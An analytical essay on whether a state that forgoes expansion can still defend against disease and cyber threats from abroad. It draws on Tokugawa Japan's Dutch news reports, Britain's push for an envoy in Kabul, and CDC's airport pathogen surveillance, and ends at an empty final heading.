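# Defenses that require reach beyond one's own territory

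## What outward reach means and why a restrained actor might need it

A country may want no more territory, no garrisons abroad and no say in its neighbors' affairs, but its people will still catch viruses that began to spread on another continent. Criminals and foreign intelligence services will still break into the computer systems of its hospitals and power companies from abroad, and other states' satellites will still pass overhead. To protect itself, the country may need to know what is happening outside its borders, and it may sometimes want to act there. The question is whether it can do so without giving up its restraint.

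Scholars of international politics have mostly asked whether a state that wants only to keep its land ends up taking more land to protect it. Disease and computer intrusion change the problem, because an attacker can use either to do great harm without capturing any territory.

A restrained actor is a state, coalition or civilization that has chosen not to extend its control beyond what it already holds. Outward reach is any observation, action or control that an actor exercises outside its own territory. The alternative is protection at home, which works inside one's own territory regardless of where the threat comes from. For example, a vaccine works wherever the virus arose, and repairing a software flaw shuts out both domestic and foreign intruders.

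### Why an actor might choose restraint

An actor's reason for holding back decides which kinds of reach it can accept. If the reason is legal, such as a constitution or treaty that forbids using force abroad, a government can often still do what a host country invites it to do. If the reason is prudence, a state can accept a radar station abroad, but it should worry about what it will have to build to guard the station. Jervis (1978) observed in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that a state which gains power usually gains commitments too, and then needs still more power to meet them. If the reason is ethical, because the actor thinks other people have a right to govern themselves, then the reach it can accept depends almost entirely on their consent.

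The least familiar motive is doubt about one's own values. In *The Precipice* (2020), the philosopher Toby Ord proposed that humanity should first make itself safe from destruction and then enter a "long reflection", a period for working out what kind of future is worth having before anyone does something irreversible on a cosmic scale. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Long reflection* lists suggested lengths from centuries to millions of years. The essay *For A Deep Reflection* gives the main reason for waiting: if people had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago, they might have taken slavery with them.

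Critics of the idea, including the economist Robin Hanson, point to a problem for every restrained actor. As the EA Forum entry summarizes it, nearly eliminating the risk of catastrophe would almost certainly require large, irreversible decisions about world government, human enhancement and space settlement, which are the decisions Ord wants people to think about first. The objection is strong against anyone who hopes for near-perfect safety before reflection begins, but weaker against modest measures. In *The Precipice*, a Future of Life Institute interview about the book, Ord's examples of protective technology include better biological surveillance, which could reveal the release of a bioweapon early enough for people to contain it. Such surveillance doesn't commit anyone to a theory of the good, but it has to work wherever someone might release the weapon, including in other people's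 territory.

### Levels of reach, and consent

Reach comes in degrees. At the lowest level, an actor only receives information that others send or carry to it. At the second, it observes abroad with its own people or instruments. At the third, it acts to change something abroad. At the highest, it controls a place abroad, deciding over a lasting period who may do what there.

Reach at any level can be either consented or uninvited. It is consented if the government or owner of the place concerned has agreed to it, and uninvited otherwise.

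| Level | Consented | Uninvited |
|---|---|---|
| Receiving information | A health ministry reads outbreak notices that a neighboring government sends it | The ministry hears from travelers about an outbreak that their government wants to hide |
| Observing abroad | An air force runs a radar on an ally's soil | An intelligence service watches attackers from inside a foreign company's network |
| Acting abroad | A cyber team removes intruders from a partner's network at the partner's request | The team disables a server in a country whose government knows nothing about it |
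| Controlling abroad | A navy leases a harbor and runs it | An army occupies a strip beyond the border as a buffer |

A higher level of reach is not always a worse offense. Many governments would probably rather invite a foreign team to repair their networks than have a foreign spy look through them without permission, even if the spy changes nothing.

The lower levels might still lead to the higher ones. British India is the classic example of reach that grew. Jervis writes that once Britain held India, it had to treat Russia as a neighbor. It also needed safe sea lanes, so it could not let a rival get into a position to menace South Africa or, later, Egypt. The British statesman Arthur Balfour complained that every five years or so he discovered a new region that Britain had to guard to protect India's "gateways", which were "getting further and further away from India". Jervis thought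 that expansion was especially likely to lead to more expansion where no other great power stood in the way, and that influence often grows in a similar way.

But Britain in India was hardly a restrained actor. It began with conquest, at the top of the scale, and its later needs came from having distant territory to defend. The example gives a good reason to fear controlling territory abroad, but it is much weaker evidence that a state that buys foreign news or runs a radar in a friendly country will go on to seek more reach.

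### What attack and defense cost

Whether an actor needs to reach beyond its own territory depends partly on the cost of protection at home. The usual measure is the offense-defense balance, which compares the cost of an attack with the cost of defending against it. If a defender can stop a $3 million attack for $1 million, the ratio is 3:1 and the defense has the advantage. A ratio of 1:2, where a $1 million attack costs $2 million to stop, favors the attacker. Definitions vary, and Glaser and Kaufmann's *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?* compares the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory with the cost of the defender's forces, a measure better suited to armies than to biological threats.

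The balance between offense and defense depends on the attacker, the target and the aim, so a country can be very hard to invade but very easy to infect. In a 2026 essay, The Course Correct, a blog that covers risks from AI and biotechnology, used made-up countries to argue against speaking of a single balance. Seizing half of a mountainous country might cost three times as much as defending it (3:1). Seizing all of it might bring the ratio down to 1:1, because a small population cannot hold every valley. Against another country with a long, exposed coast, the same attacker might have a ratio of 1:2.

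Any pair of rivals also has two ratios of attack spending to defense spending, one for each direction of attack. Suppose the attacker in the essay faces 3:1 when it invades its mountainous neighbor but 1:6 when the neighbor invades it. It must spend three times as much as the neighbor to attack, but six times as much to defend itself, so it may be tempted to strike first even though attack is expensive. Multiplying the two ratios gives 1:2, a rough sign that the relationship as a whole favors attack. A country with no wish to expand can be in this position simply because it is exposed.

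Protection at home can also do harm. The exposed country in the essay builds walls against its neighbor's army. Another rival has a stock of contagious germs, which it has never used for fear that the disease would spread back to its own people. The walls make that spread less likely, so the rival has one less reason to hold off. The story is invented, but it shows that defense against one threat can make another worse.

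The balance can also shift as both sides spend more. *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit software flaws. In both models, growing investment helped the attacker when spending was low and the defender when it was high.

A toy calculation shows how better tools for finding software flaws could help attackers at first and defenders later. Suppose an attacker and a defender search the same program, each with the same chance of finding a certain flaw, and the attacker succeeds only if it finds the flaw and the defender misses it. If each has a 10 percent chance, the attacker succeeds 9 percent of the time (0.1 × 0.9). If both search harder and the chance rises to 50 percent, the attacker succeeds 25 percent of the time. At 99 percent, the figure drops to about 1 percent. If AI makes the search easier for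 everyone, a country might become more vulnerable before it becomes safer, and might want outside information about attackers mainly during the vulnerable period.

States have a strong incentive to reach beyond their borders when defense at home costs too much. Jervis thought the situation was worst when technology, strategy or existing commitments left expansion as the only route to security, because even states that wanted nothing new then had to behave like aggressors. Van Evera (1998) made this part of a general theory in *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*. He argued that borders are hard to defend where conquest is easy, so even moderate states want wider ones and care more about who governs next door. The political scientist James Fearon suggested that easy conquest should make states more careful, since they could lose everything in a war. Van Evera accepted the logic but found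 very few policymakers who had reasoned that way.

There are two reasons not to apply this theory directly to disease and computer intrusion. First, Van Evera uses "offense" to mean taking and holding territory, and a wider border does little against a virus or a stolen password. In those cases a defender mostly wants information from abroad, which is the lowest level on the scale of reach. Second, Van Evera judges that states believe attack has the advantage more often than it does, and that they act on this belief. A government that overrates a threat can therefore convince itself that it needs to extend its reach when it does not.

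### How defense can alarm others

Reach can also create a security dilemma, in which the steps one actor takes for its own safety make others less safe and provoke a response. Jervis contrasts this with ordinary life, where a person can put bars on the windows without alarming the neighbors. Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but a navy of that size could also raid any coast and cut off any country's trade. Other states therefore had reason to fear it, whatever the British intended.

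The severity of the dilemma depends heavily on whether others can tell defense from offense. If they can, a state can arm in a way that shows it intends only to defend itself, and its neighbors can treat any offensive weapons it acquires as a warning. If they cannot, any arms purchase might be preparation for an attack. Jervis also considered whether attack or defense has the advantage. The world is most dangerous when attack has the advantage and looks just like defense, which he thought was close to the situation in Europe before 1914, and safest when defense has the advantage and looks different from attack. He thought most of history has been closest to a milder case, in which the two look alike but defending is easier.

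In the remaining combination, the most interesting for a restrained actor, attack has the advantage, but others can recognize preparations for it. States can then defend themselves without threatening anyone, but this restraint requires them to watch each other carefully.

Watching beyond one's own territory may alarm the neighbors if the equipment could also be used to attack them. The Spanish diplomat Salvador de Madariaga doubted that anyone could sort weapons into offensive and defensive, since the answer changed "according to which end of it you are looking at". Jervis accepted that many cases are unclear but thought some were easy, such as a line of forts, which cannot be used to invade. He also classed systems that warn of an attack as defensive, and said that nuclear warning systems in particular do not make a first strike easier. This suggests that an actor who needs only warning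 could get it without seeming to threaten anyone, provided its equipment can do nothing but warn. An operator with access to a foreign network, however, may be able to read the files or wipe them, and the network's owner cannot know which the operator intends.

The need to watch also depends on how much warning time an actor needs. Warning time is the interval between learning of a threat and being harmed by it. After the Napoleonic Wars, Jervis writes, Britain could afford to wait until an aggressor had shown its intentions, because it was an island with stable politics. Austria, surrounded by strong powers, would have been in grave danger by then. Its foreign minister, Metternich, therefore claimed a right to supervise the internal politics of smaller states, a doctrine British leaders rejected. Much of this disagreement came from their different situations. An actor in Austria's position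 can try to learn of threats sooner, which usually requires reach, or it can become resilient enough at home to withstand threats it learns of late.

### Restraint as a strategy for the AI era

In American foreign policy, "restraint" is also the name of a grand strategy, a theory of how a state can best make itself secure. In *AI and Grand Strategy* (Center for Strategic and International Studies, 2026), Erica Lonergan and Benjamin Jensen argue that restraint suits the age of AI better than rival strategies do. They reason that the United States is already very secure because of its favorable position and nuclear deterrent, and that a Chinese lead in AI would matter only if it grew large enough to endanger the American homeland. Because they think AI raises the value of economic strength, they would put domestic investment in computing, energy and supply chains ahead of overseas military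 commitments. They add that if machines can take over work from soldiers and intelligence officers, the armed forces could shrink without losing combat power.

Lonergan and Jensen's plan would have the United States work with other countries rather than isolate itself. They point out that it cannot easily bring home the chipmaking skills of firms in Taiwan, South Korea, the Netherlands, Germany and Japan, and that China controls 98 percent of the world's gallium supply and processes 90 percent of its rare earths. They want looser economic partnerships to take over much of what military alliances do now. Most of the reach gained this way would have the partners' consent.

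Lonergan and Jensen's case concerns military commitments and economics, and doesn't address early warning of disease or computer attack. The premise that the homeland is already safe is much weaker for those threats. Nuclear weapons may deter an enemy that can be identified and located, but they do nothing about a virus that has spread from animals to people, and little about an intruder nobody can identify. A state could accept their whole argument about troops and trade and still have to decide how much it needs to monitor abroad.

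### Three tests

A defensive need forces a restrained actor into reach it meant to forgo only if three questions all come out badly.

- Is protection inadequate without the reach? The fair comparison is with the best protection at home that the actor could afford, including measures it has neglected. Since governments often overrate threats, the fact that one of them felt a need for reach is weak evidence that it had one.
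- Can the actor get the protection by consent, or from others who already have it? Jervis noted that if some international authority could guarantee states their wartime supplies, they would lose this motive for seizing the sources. The same may be true of warnings. Whoever provides them can also stop, so an arrangement of this kind is worth only as much as its reliability in a crisis.
- Is it the kind of reach the actor meant to forgo? This goes back to the motive. A state that has sworn off conquest breaks no promise when it reads foreign outbreak reports. One that objects to interfering in other people's affairs should mind a secret foothold in a foreign network, even if it never uses the foothold to do damage. A civilization unsure of its own values can send out a telescope with an easy mind, but settling a planet in order to guard it is much harder to take back. And if reach tends to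 grow, the actor has to judge it by where it is likely to end up.

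## Two historical cases: Dutch news reports to Japan and the British envoy to Kabul

It takes decades to find out whether a defense's reach grows, and most modern arrangements for watching computer attackers or foreign outbreaks are too recent to judge. Two older cases can be studied from start to finish. Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, its military rulers from 1603 to 1868, kept out nearly all Westerners but required Dutch traders to report on events abroad. The government of British India, which feared Russia, argued for years about whether it needed its own officer in Kabul, then fought a war to put one there.

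### News as the price of trade

Japan's government, the shogunate, wanted foreign news because it feared an invasion. It had expelled the Portuguese and Spanish by 1639, and in 1640 it executed the leading members of a Portuguese mission that came to ask for trade again, so a fleet might follow to take revenge. Matsukata's *From the Threat of Roman Catholicism to the Shadow of Western Imperialism* recounts that when the shogunate moved the Dutch to Nagasaki in 1641, it made news of Portuguese and Spanish plans one of the main conditions of their staying. This was reach at the lowest level, and it was by consent. Japan forbade its own people to travel abroad, so it needed foreigners to bring it news, and the Dutch agreed to report because they wanted to remain the only Europeans trading there.

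When a Dutch ship arrived, usually once a year, Japanese interpreters interviewed the head of the Dutch trading post about events abroad. From 1666 the shogunate in Edo (now Tokyo) wanted the answers in writing, so the interpreters wrote a Japanese text, the head of the post signed it, and the Nagasaki magistrate sent it to Edo.

Officials in Nagasaki could also check what the Dutch told them. A second group of interpreters questioned the captains of junks from China and Southeast Asia, and other news came in through Korea and the Ryukyu Islands. In 1683 a Siamese junk brought news that Chinese troops had taken over Cambodia. The magistrate sent interpreters to ask the Dutch about it, and was angry that they had not mentioned it themselves. From the next year on, the Dutch took more care to pass on news from Siam.

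These checks weakened after 1715, when Japan cut the trade to two Dutch ships and one Siamese junk a year. By the 1750s the Dutch were almost Japan's only source of news from beyond China. In 1758 Herbert Vermeulen, the head of the post, wrote to his superiors that the Japanese "would believe almost everything". He had told the Japanese that a war in Bengal was the reason his company brought so little Bengali silk. The war was real, but the company no longer wanted to import the silk because it made no profit. In 1809 the Dutch reported that Napoleon's brother had become king of Holland after the Dutch royal family adopted him, when in fact Napoleon had put him on the throne. Because Russian and British ships had by then brought other versions of events to Nagasaki, officials questioned the head of the post closely, and he decided to admit that the Dutch prince was living in exile in England.

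The Opium War of 1839–42, in which Britain defeated China, made the reports much more important. From 1840 the Dutch colonial government in Batavia, now Jakarta, added a special yearly report on the war, and from 1846 these reports covered other countries too (University of Tokyo, 2013). The shogunate also began to require the original Dutch text along with the translation, with good reason. *King Willem II's 1844 Letter to the Shogun* (Matsukata, 2011) shows that information often changed or disappeared between the Dutch and Edo. The head of the post chose what to disclose, and a former head accused the interpreters of hiding some documents and deliberately mistranslating others.

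In one case a report alone seems to have made Japan safer. In July 1842 a new head of the post said that Britain planned to send ships to force open Japan's ports once the war in China ended. Less than six weeks later the shogunate withdrew its standing 1825 order to drive off foreign ships by force, and told coastal authorities to supply them with firewood and water. Little is known about how officials reached the decision, but Matsukata thinks the Dutch news was the immediate cause. If so, the news removed one likely cause of an accidental war with Britain.

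The shogunate welcomed Dutch advice less than Dutch news. In 1844 King Willem II of the Netherlands wrote to the shogun, urging him to soften the laws against foreigners before war destroyed Japan. The shogunate replied that its ancestral laws forbade such correspondence and told the Dutch to send no more letters. In a letter attributed to him, the Nagasaki magistrate called the Dutch "sly" for always trying to act as go-between. The charge had some merit, as Matsukata concludes that the king mainly wanted to learn whether Japan meant to open to other traders, because the Dutch hoped to keep the trade to themselves.

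### A year's notice of Perry

In 1852, at the request of the American government, the head of the Dutch post told the shogunate that an American envoy would come to Edo the next year with several warships. The Dutch also had their own draft treaty ready to propose. The Nagasaki magistrate at first refused the letter containing the warning and accepted it only in September, on condition that nobody expect an answer.

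A second warning came from the south. On his way to Japan, Commodore Matthew Perry stopped in the Ryukyu Islands, which the Japanese domain of Satsuma had dominated since invading them in 1609. Satsuma sent word to Edo, and Rüegg (2025), in *Naval Technology and the Geopolitics of the Kuroshio Highway*, dates its arrival to May 26, 1853, about six weeks before Perry appeared. This confirmed the news from the foreign merchants Japan allowed to live at Nagasaki, who had given a year's notice. Japan's control of the islands, the highest level of reach, therefore gave it much less warning time than the merchants did.

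The government did almost nothing to guard the coast that year, for reasons Mitani gives in *How Do People Respond to an Anticipated Future Crisis?*. Edo castle had burned down a few months before the warning, and rebuilding it left nothing for forts. A survey had shown that the defenses of Edo Bay could not cope with more than one armed Western ship. Finance officials opposed new spending because they thought higher taxes would set off riots. Abe Masahiro, the head of the government, kept quiet about the warning to avoid inflaming public opinion and waited for the Americans to come, hoping that the sight of them would persuade the finance officials to pay for defenses.

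Japan Today's *Commodore Perry's Black Ships deliver a letter to Japan in July 1853*, a popular account, adds that an earlier Dutch report of British ships that never came had somewhat reduced trust in the Dutch. That may be so, but Abe seems to have expected Perry and lacked the means to stop him.

The warning changed how Japan received Perry. Because Abe knew he could not win a fight, he had more or less settled on negotiation before Perry arrived with four ships in July 1853. Abe accepted the American president's letter, and agreed to a treaty when Perry returned with a larger fleet in 1854. Columbia University's teaching materials describe this as surrender to all the American demands. Mitani is more generous, pointing out that the treaty opened two ports for supplies but contained nothing on trade or diplomatic relations, and that Japan avoided the large wars and loss of territory that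 China had suffered. Both descriptions seem fair. The shogunate gave up the seclusion it had defended for two centuries, but Japan got time to import Western ships, guns and teachers. Many samurai thought it humiliating that their government had accepted the treaties without resisting, and their anger helped bring down the shogunate in 1868.

Information alone protected Japan from a war it would have lost, but it could not keep Perry out. More reach probably would not have helped. A Japanese agent in Washington would have learned much the same thing as the Dutch, and Edo Bay would still have needed guns. When Perry arrived, Japan had known about the danger for sixty years but had worked on its defenses at home only in bursts. In 1793 Matsudaira Sadanobu, then the shogun's chief minister, began planning defenses for the coast around Edo, but he lost office that year and his successors dropped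 the plan. Officials surveyed the coast again after the Opium War but, according to The Japan Society, abandoned most of the resulting plans after 1843 because of the cost. Rüegg does credit Abe with steady improvements from 1845 on.

For more than two centuries, Japan got foreign news from the Dutch, and this did not lead it to post anyone abroad. Around 1800, however, it absorbed Ezo, the northern island now called Hokkaido, because it feared Russia. The fear that made Japan listen to foreign reports also made it take land, but that land lay next to its northern border, and getting the Dutch reports did not require taking it.

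### Whether to watch Russia from Kabul

British India had a much stronger army than Japan, and its rival, Russia, was moving closer, conquering most of the Central Asian states north of Afghanistan in the 1860s and 1870s. John Lawrence, the British viceroy (governor) of India from 1864 to 1869, thought it best to hold the existing frontier. He stayed out of an Afghan civil war and recognized whichever prince held Kabul. Supporters of the policy thought the Afghans would turn against either empire if it advanced. The policy became known as "masterly inactivity". *'Masterly inactivity'*, a dissertation on Lawrence, calls the phrase alluring but misleading.

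Henry Rawlinson, who sat on the council that advised the minister for India in London, was the best-known supporter of the opposite view, the "forward policy". He and his allies wanted Britain to secure influence in Afghanistan before Russia did. In its mildest form, the policy called for observation. One article in the *Scrapbook of newspaper cuttings about Afghanistan* describes a plan to place agents at Herat, Kabul and Kandahar "to watch the Russians", with an army post at Quetta, on the route to southern Afghanistan.

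Some people at the time saw that the plan might go beyond observation. A writer in another article from the same *Scrapbook of newspaper cuttings* wanted British officers to have "effective control" over the politics of the peoples beyond the border, then asked how they could get it without annexation or an almost equally complete protectorate, backed by force. The army post at Quetta caused trouble at once. According to the article describing the plan for agents, it deeply offended the Afghan ruler, the amir Shir Ali, and perhaps did more than anything else to push him toward Russia. Britain's attempt to get a better view of its rival had made a security dilemma worse.

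*Beyond the 'Great Game'*, Morrison's study of Russian, British, Indian and Uzbek archives, shows that the Indian government already knew a lot without a resident envoy. It had a newswriter in Kabul, an agent who sent regular reports on the amir's court. Since at least 1870 it had been monitoring letters to the amir from Konstantin von Kaufman, the governor of Russian Turkestan. Merchants trading with Bukhara also brought rumors. Many of the reports were wrong in detail, but they came early.

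Lord Lytton, who became viceroy in 1876, wanted a permanent mission anyway. He feared that Russian influence in Kabul would damage British prestige and stir up unrest in India, though he wrote that he did not expect "a wild Russian invasion of India". A newswriter could report on Russian influence but could do little to counter it. The envoy was supposed to both observe and put pressure on the amir, Shir Ali. Treaty talks failed in 1877, when Shir Ali's negotiator said he had no power to sign and then died. Shir Ali offered to send another, but Lytton had already decided that the amir was stalling.

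### From a refused mission to war

In April 1878, when Britain and Russia were close to war over the Balkans, Russian officials considered how to pressure India. One of them said that an attack would take at least 150,000 men and that nobody could supply them. The officials decided instead to march a much smaller force toward the Afghan frontier as a threat, and to send General Nikolai Stoletov to Kabul with an offer of friendship. Morrison thinks Stoletov's mission was almost an afterthought.

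In early June the newswriter reported that the amir, Shir Ali, had told the Russians he could not receive an envoy, and that he feared losing his kingdom whichever power he chose. Stoletov came anyway and reached Kabul on August 10. By then the tsar had called off the troop movements, because a congress in Berlin had settled the Balkan crisis. The British did not learn this for months, and a British envoy in Kabul would probably not have known it either, since the decision was made in St. Petersburg.

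Lytton wrote to London on August 3 that Russia's action "fortunately affords us a convenient opportunity" to try again for better relations with the amir, Shir Ali. He planned to tell the amir that a British mission was on its way and that he must receive it with the same honors as the Russian one. The mission had an escort of about 300 soldiers. In September the amir's officers turned the mission back at the entrance to the Khyber Pass. Britain sent an ultimatum in November and then invaded. The Russians, who had never expected this, advised Shir Ali to make peace and refused to send troops. He fled north, hoping to plead his case in St. Petersburg, but died in Afghanistan early in 1879.

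His son Yaqub Khan signed the Treaty of Gandamak in May 1879, within three years of Britain's request for an observer. He accepted a British envoy in Kabul, let Britain run his foreign relations, and handed over control of the Khyber Pass and several border districts in return for a yearly subsidy.

The envoy, Louis Cavagnari, lived in Kabul for about six weeks. In September 1879 a mob killed him and his escort, and British troops returned to the city. In July 1880 Britain recognized a new amir, Abdur Rahman, who had spent years in exile on Russian territory. Days later an Afghan army destroyed a British force at Maiwand. The British army withdrew from Afghanistan in 1881, according to Adye's *Indian Frontier Policy*.

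### Did defense require the envoy?

In *The "Turbulent Frontier" as a Factor in British Expansion* (1960), the historian John Galbraith tried to explain why Britain kept gaining territory that its government said it did not want. He describes mid-nineteenth-century politicians and businessmen who thought colonies were a waste of money unless they paid their own way. An act of 1784 had declared against aggression in India. Yet British rule spread in India, Malaya and southern Africa. Galbraith argued that disorder beyond a border drew governors across it. They were far from London and had wide powers, so they could act first and explain later. Each advance gave them a new border, with new disorder on the other side. Russia's foreign minister, Alexander Gorchakov, made a similar point about his own country's advance in 1864, writing that the hardest thing was "knowing how to stop".

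If Galbraith's account fits the Afghan war, even a government that wanted only to observe could have drifted into conquest. The account does fit in part, because Lytton pushed harder than his superiors and the Foreign Office accepted his view somewhat reluctantly.

But the decision to invade was deliberate. *Inadvertent Expansion*, a later study of 258 cases in which great powers gained territory between 1816 and 2014, counts a case as intentional if leaders in the capital ordered it. Lytton could reach London by telegraph, and he had its permission for the mission and the war. Disorder on the frontier was not the main reason for the invasion. Lytton had wanted a mission since 1876, and Morrison concludes that well before the Russians moved, he was looking for an excuse to send one, by force if necessary. Morrison also cites another historian's argument that Lytton considered breaking up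 Afghanistan and annexing the Kandahar region.

In Lytton's defense, the Russian threat was real. Stoletov drafted an agreement that would have put Afghanistan under Russian protection, and von Kaufman asked for a permanent garrison there. A British resident with authority to promise help might have given Shir Ali the confidence to turn the Russians away. This is the best argument for the envoy, but it depends on the promise of help, which Britain could have made without demanding a residence in Kabul. The newswriter and the intercepted letters were enough to provide warning. Lytton had evidence that Shir Ali did not want the Russians, but he still treated their arrival as proof that the amir had sided with them.

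So defense did not require the envoy. Lytton probably believed in the danger, but he used it to justify a policy he already wanted. The turbulent frontier explains the second half of the war better than the first. Cavagnari needed protection once he was in Kabul, and after a mob killed him, British officials felt they had to punish the city. The newswriter had never given Britain a reason to send an army. Farrell's *Living with the Problem* describes how fighting in the borderlands outlasted the war and how the British found it hard to separate that fighting from their dealings with the Afghan state.

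Under the settlement with Abdur Rahman, Britain gave up its demand for a British envoy in Kabul and accepted a Muslim agent, an arrangement close to the one it had before the war. The later peace with Russia shows that Britain could manage without the envoy it had gone to war to install. It doesn't prove that Lawrence's policy would have worked, because Britain kept control of Afghanistan's foreign relations.

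## Detecting foreign outbreaks at one's own airports

A country can learn about foreign diseases by testing people who arrive at its airports, much as Tokugawa Japan got its foreign news by questioning people who arrived at Nagasaki. Unlike questioning, testing doesn't depend on what travelers choose to tell. Infected passengers carry a virus in their noses and leave traces of it in aircraft toilets. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) collects samples from both sources under its Traveler-based Genomic Surveillance program. Genomic surveillance means reading the genetic code of viruses and other pathogens to track which ones are spreading and how they are changing.

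Airport sampling involves the lowest level of reach beyond U.S. territory, because it all happens on American soil and CDC only receives what travelers bring. Volunteers agree to be swabbed, but the governments of the countries they have visited have no say. CBS News noted in *How disease detectives are hunting for viruses at major U.S. airports* that officials can trace a virus back along a flight path, which is especially useful when a foreign government is reluctant to share its data.

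### How the program works

In early 2021, US health officials wanted to know quickly which new variants of the COVID-19 virus were entering the country. They needed people who could recruit and test passengers inside airports, and found them at a company that had offered spa services to travelers before switching to COVID tests. Friedman, Morfino and Ernst (2025), in *Leveraging a Strategic Public–Private Partnership to Launch an Airport-Based Pathogen Monitoring Program*, describe how this company, CDC and the biotechnology firm Ginkgo began a pilot in September 2021 and expanded it within days when the Omicron variant appeared that November.

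A passenger who volunteers gives written consent, answers a short anonymous questionnaire about recent travel, and takes two swabs from their own nose. According to CDC's *Agency Forms Undergoing Paperwork Reduction Act Review*, a notice from June 2026, laboratory staff combine one swab from each of five to ten people and test the pool by PCR, which copies a chosen stretch of genetic material until there is enough to detect. One negative test clears everyone in the pool. If the pool tests positive, the staff test each person's second swab separately and may sequence the virus, reading its full genetic code.

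CDC collects aircraft wastewater in two ways. Workers can attach a sampling device while a truck empties the toilets of a single plane, which ties the result to one flight. An automatic sampler can also draw from the airport's triturator, where the trucks unload, combining a day's waste from many flights. Laboratories test these samples by PCR too, and sequence some of the positive ones. The partners aimed to report PCR results within 24 to 48 hours of collection and sequences within 10 days. CDC puts the sequences in public databases, where foreign scientists can also use them.

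CDC (2026) announced that by January 2026 the program had tested more than a million volunteers and 2,600 wastewater samples. The program's head, Heather Reese, told ASTHO (2026), the association of US state health officials, that the volunteers in a typical week come from more than 130 countries. CDC expects about 400,000 volunteers a year, or roughly one in 250 of the more than 100 million international travelers who pass through US airports. Wastewater covers passengers who don't volunteer, but in early 2025 CDC was collecting it at only four of an estimated 333 US airports that receive passengers from abroad.

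### What it has found

The best-documented detection, in August 2023, was of BA.2.86, a COVID-19 variant with more than 30 changes in the protein that the virus uses to enter cells. Scientists in Denmark and Israel identified the variant on August 13 and 14. *Early Identification of the SARS-CoV-2 Omicron BA.2.86 Variant* (Bart, Rothstein and colleagues, 2023) describes the US detection. A traveler gave a swab at Dulles airport, near Washington, on August 10. Sequencing showed BA.2.86 in a pool of ten swabs on August 17, and further tests traced it to one person on August 20. That person lived in the United States and was returning from a trip to Japan that had lasted 15 to 30 days. CDC told the Japanese health authorities and submitted the sequence to an international database the next day. The first BA.2.86 sequence from Japan followed 17 days later.

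The Dulles swab gave CDC evidence about BA.2.86 in Japan before any Japanese laboratory had reported the variant. Such evidence had become scarcer because laboratories worldwide were submitting 95 percent fewer COVID-19 sequences than in January 2022. The variant was already known, however, and the swab gave the United States no head start because someone in Michigan had provided a sample containing it on August 3.

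CDC also tried and failed to grow live virus from the Dulles swab. Scientists use live virus to test whether drugs and antibodies still work, and a country that cannot get it from its own travelers may have to rely on sample-sharing agreements with other governments. The program did better in the summer of 2025 with subclade K, a new branch of the H3N2 influenza virus. CDC published the first two sequences seven days before anyone else. Reese said this put doctors on alert before the American flu season and gave laboratories earlier access to the virus itself.

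CBS News reported a larger lead for some COVID variants, which appeared in aircraft wastewater three weeks before city sewage and two weeks before cases surged at doctors' offices. These results are encouraging, but most of the evidence comes from people who run the program, and nearly all of it concerns viruses that laboratories already knew how to find. Vaidya, Pandey and colleagues reviewed work in several countries in *Aircraft and Airport Wastewater Surveillance for Public Health Preparedness* (2026) and likewise judged that the strongest evidence for the method comes from COVID-19.

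### What a few days are worth

Early in an outbreak, cases tend to double at regular intervals. If they double every *T* days, a warning that arrives *L* days earlier lets the response begin with 2^(*L*/*T*) times fewer cases. With a doubling time of 3 days, a 12-day lead covers four doublings and reduces the starting number by a factor of 16, so a health service that would have started with 8,000 cases starts with 500. If cases double only every 6 days, the same lead reduces the starting number by a factor of 4.

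Laboratory delays use up the lead at the same rate. Suppose an infected traveler lands 12 days before local doctors would have noticed the disease. If a PCR result takes 2 days, 10 days of warning remain, worth a factor of about 10. If CDC needs a sequence to recognize the danger and sequencing takes 10 days, only 2 days remain, and the factor falls to about 1.6. A faster laboratory at home can therefore help as much as an observer abroad.

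The formula also assumes that somebody acts on the warning immediately. Japan, for example, had a year's notice of Perry's arrival but built almost no defenses in that time.

### The chance of catching one traveler

Border sampling can detect an outbreak only if the sample includes an infected person. If a fraction *p* of travelers is infected and CDC tests *n* of them at random, the chance of catching at least one is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. With one infected traveler in 10,000 and 5,000 tests, the chance is about 39 percent. Raising it to 95 percent takes about 30,000 tests. These figures are optimistic because they assume that the test never misses an infection and that sick people are as willing to volunteer as healthy ones.

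At 400,000 volunteers a year, CDC tests about 7,700 people a week. That gives it a 54 percent weekly chance of catching an infection carried by one traveler in 10,000. After two doublings, four in 10,000 are infected and the chance rises to 95 percent. The program will probably catch a growing outbreak, but the outbreak may double several times first.

Knowing which country infected travelers are coming from can make sampling at home a hundred times more efficient. Suppose they all come from one country, which supplies 1 percent of arrivals. If one in 10,000 travelers overall is infected, then one in 100 from that country is, and testing 300 of them gives the same 95 percent chance of finding at least one infection as testing 30,000 travelers at random. Friedman and colleagues describe how the program's staff can increase testing within hours when cases rise in a particular region, but the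 staff need news from abroad to know which region that is.

Wastewater covers far more people per sample, though many infected passengers leave no trace in it. St-Onge, Davis and colleagues (2025) collected the available estimates in *Pandemic monitoring with global aircraft-based wastewater surveillance networks*. Fewer than 36 percent of adults defecate on a long flight and fewer than 13 percent on a short one, and between 30 and 60 percent of people infected with the COVID-19 virus shed detectable amounts of it in their feces. These figures alone would give an 11 to 22 percent chance of detecting any one infected passenger on a long flight. But people also spit and throw tissues into toilets, and results from flights that brought Australians home during the pandemic suggest a chance closer to 50 percent. St-Onge and colleagues used 32 percent for each infected passenger on a sampled plane.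 They assumed that half of all international flights are sampled, which lowers the chance for each infected arrival to 16 percent.

### Airports compared with hospitals

A country that doesn't sample travelers will usually learn of a new respiratory disease when patients become seriously ill. Reddy, Tsui and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-scale model to evaluate airport wastewater surveillance and ICU genomic monitoring*, combined data on international flights with a detailed simulation of local spread to test whether aircraft wastewater or samples from intensive care units would reveal a new virus first in England and Wales. In the model, randomly sampling wastewater from 25 to 50 percent of aircraft revealed the virus 12.5 to 37.7 days earlier than intensive care samples did, depending on how the virus behaved and how hospitals tested for it.

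For a virus like the one that causes COVID-19, the lead was 22.0 to 25.6 days, and there were about 22 to 43 times fewer cases at detection. These numbers fit the doubling formula well, since the lower figures and the upper figures both imply that cases double about every five days.

This result is simulated, and Reddy and colleagues warn of false alarms, which they think follow-up tests could greatly reduce. The comparison still matters for a restrained actor because both methods work inside its own borders. It could detect an outbreak about three weeks earlier than through its hospitals, without posting anyone abroad or asking a foreign government for anything.

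### What airports abroad would add

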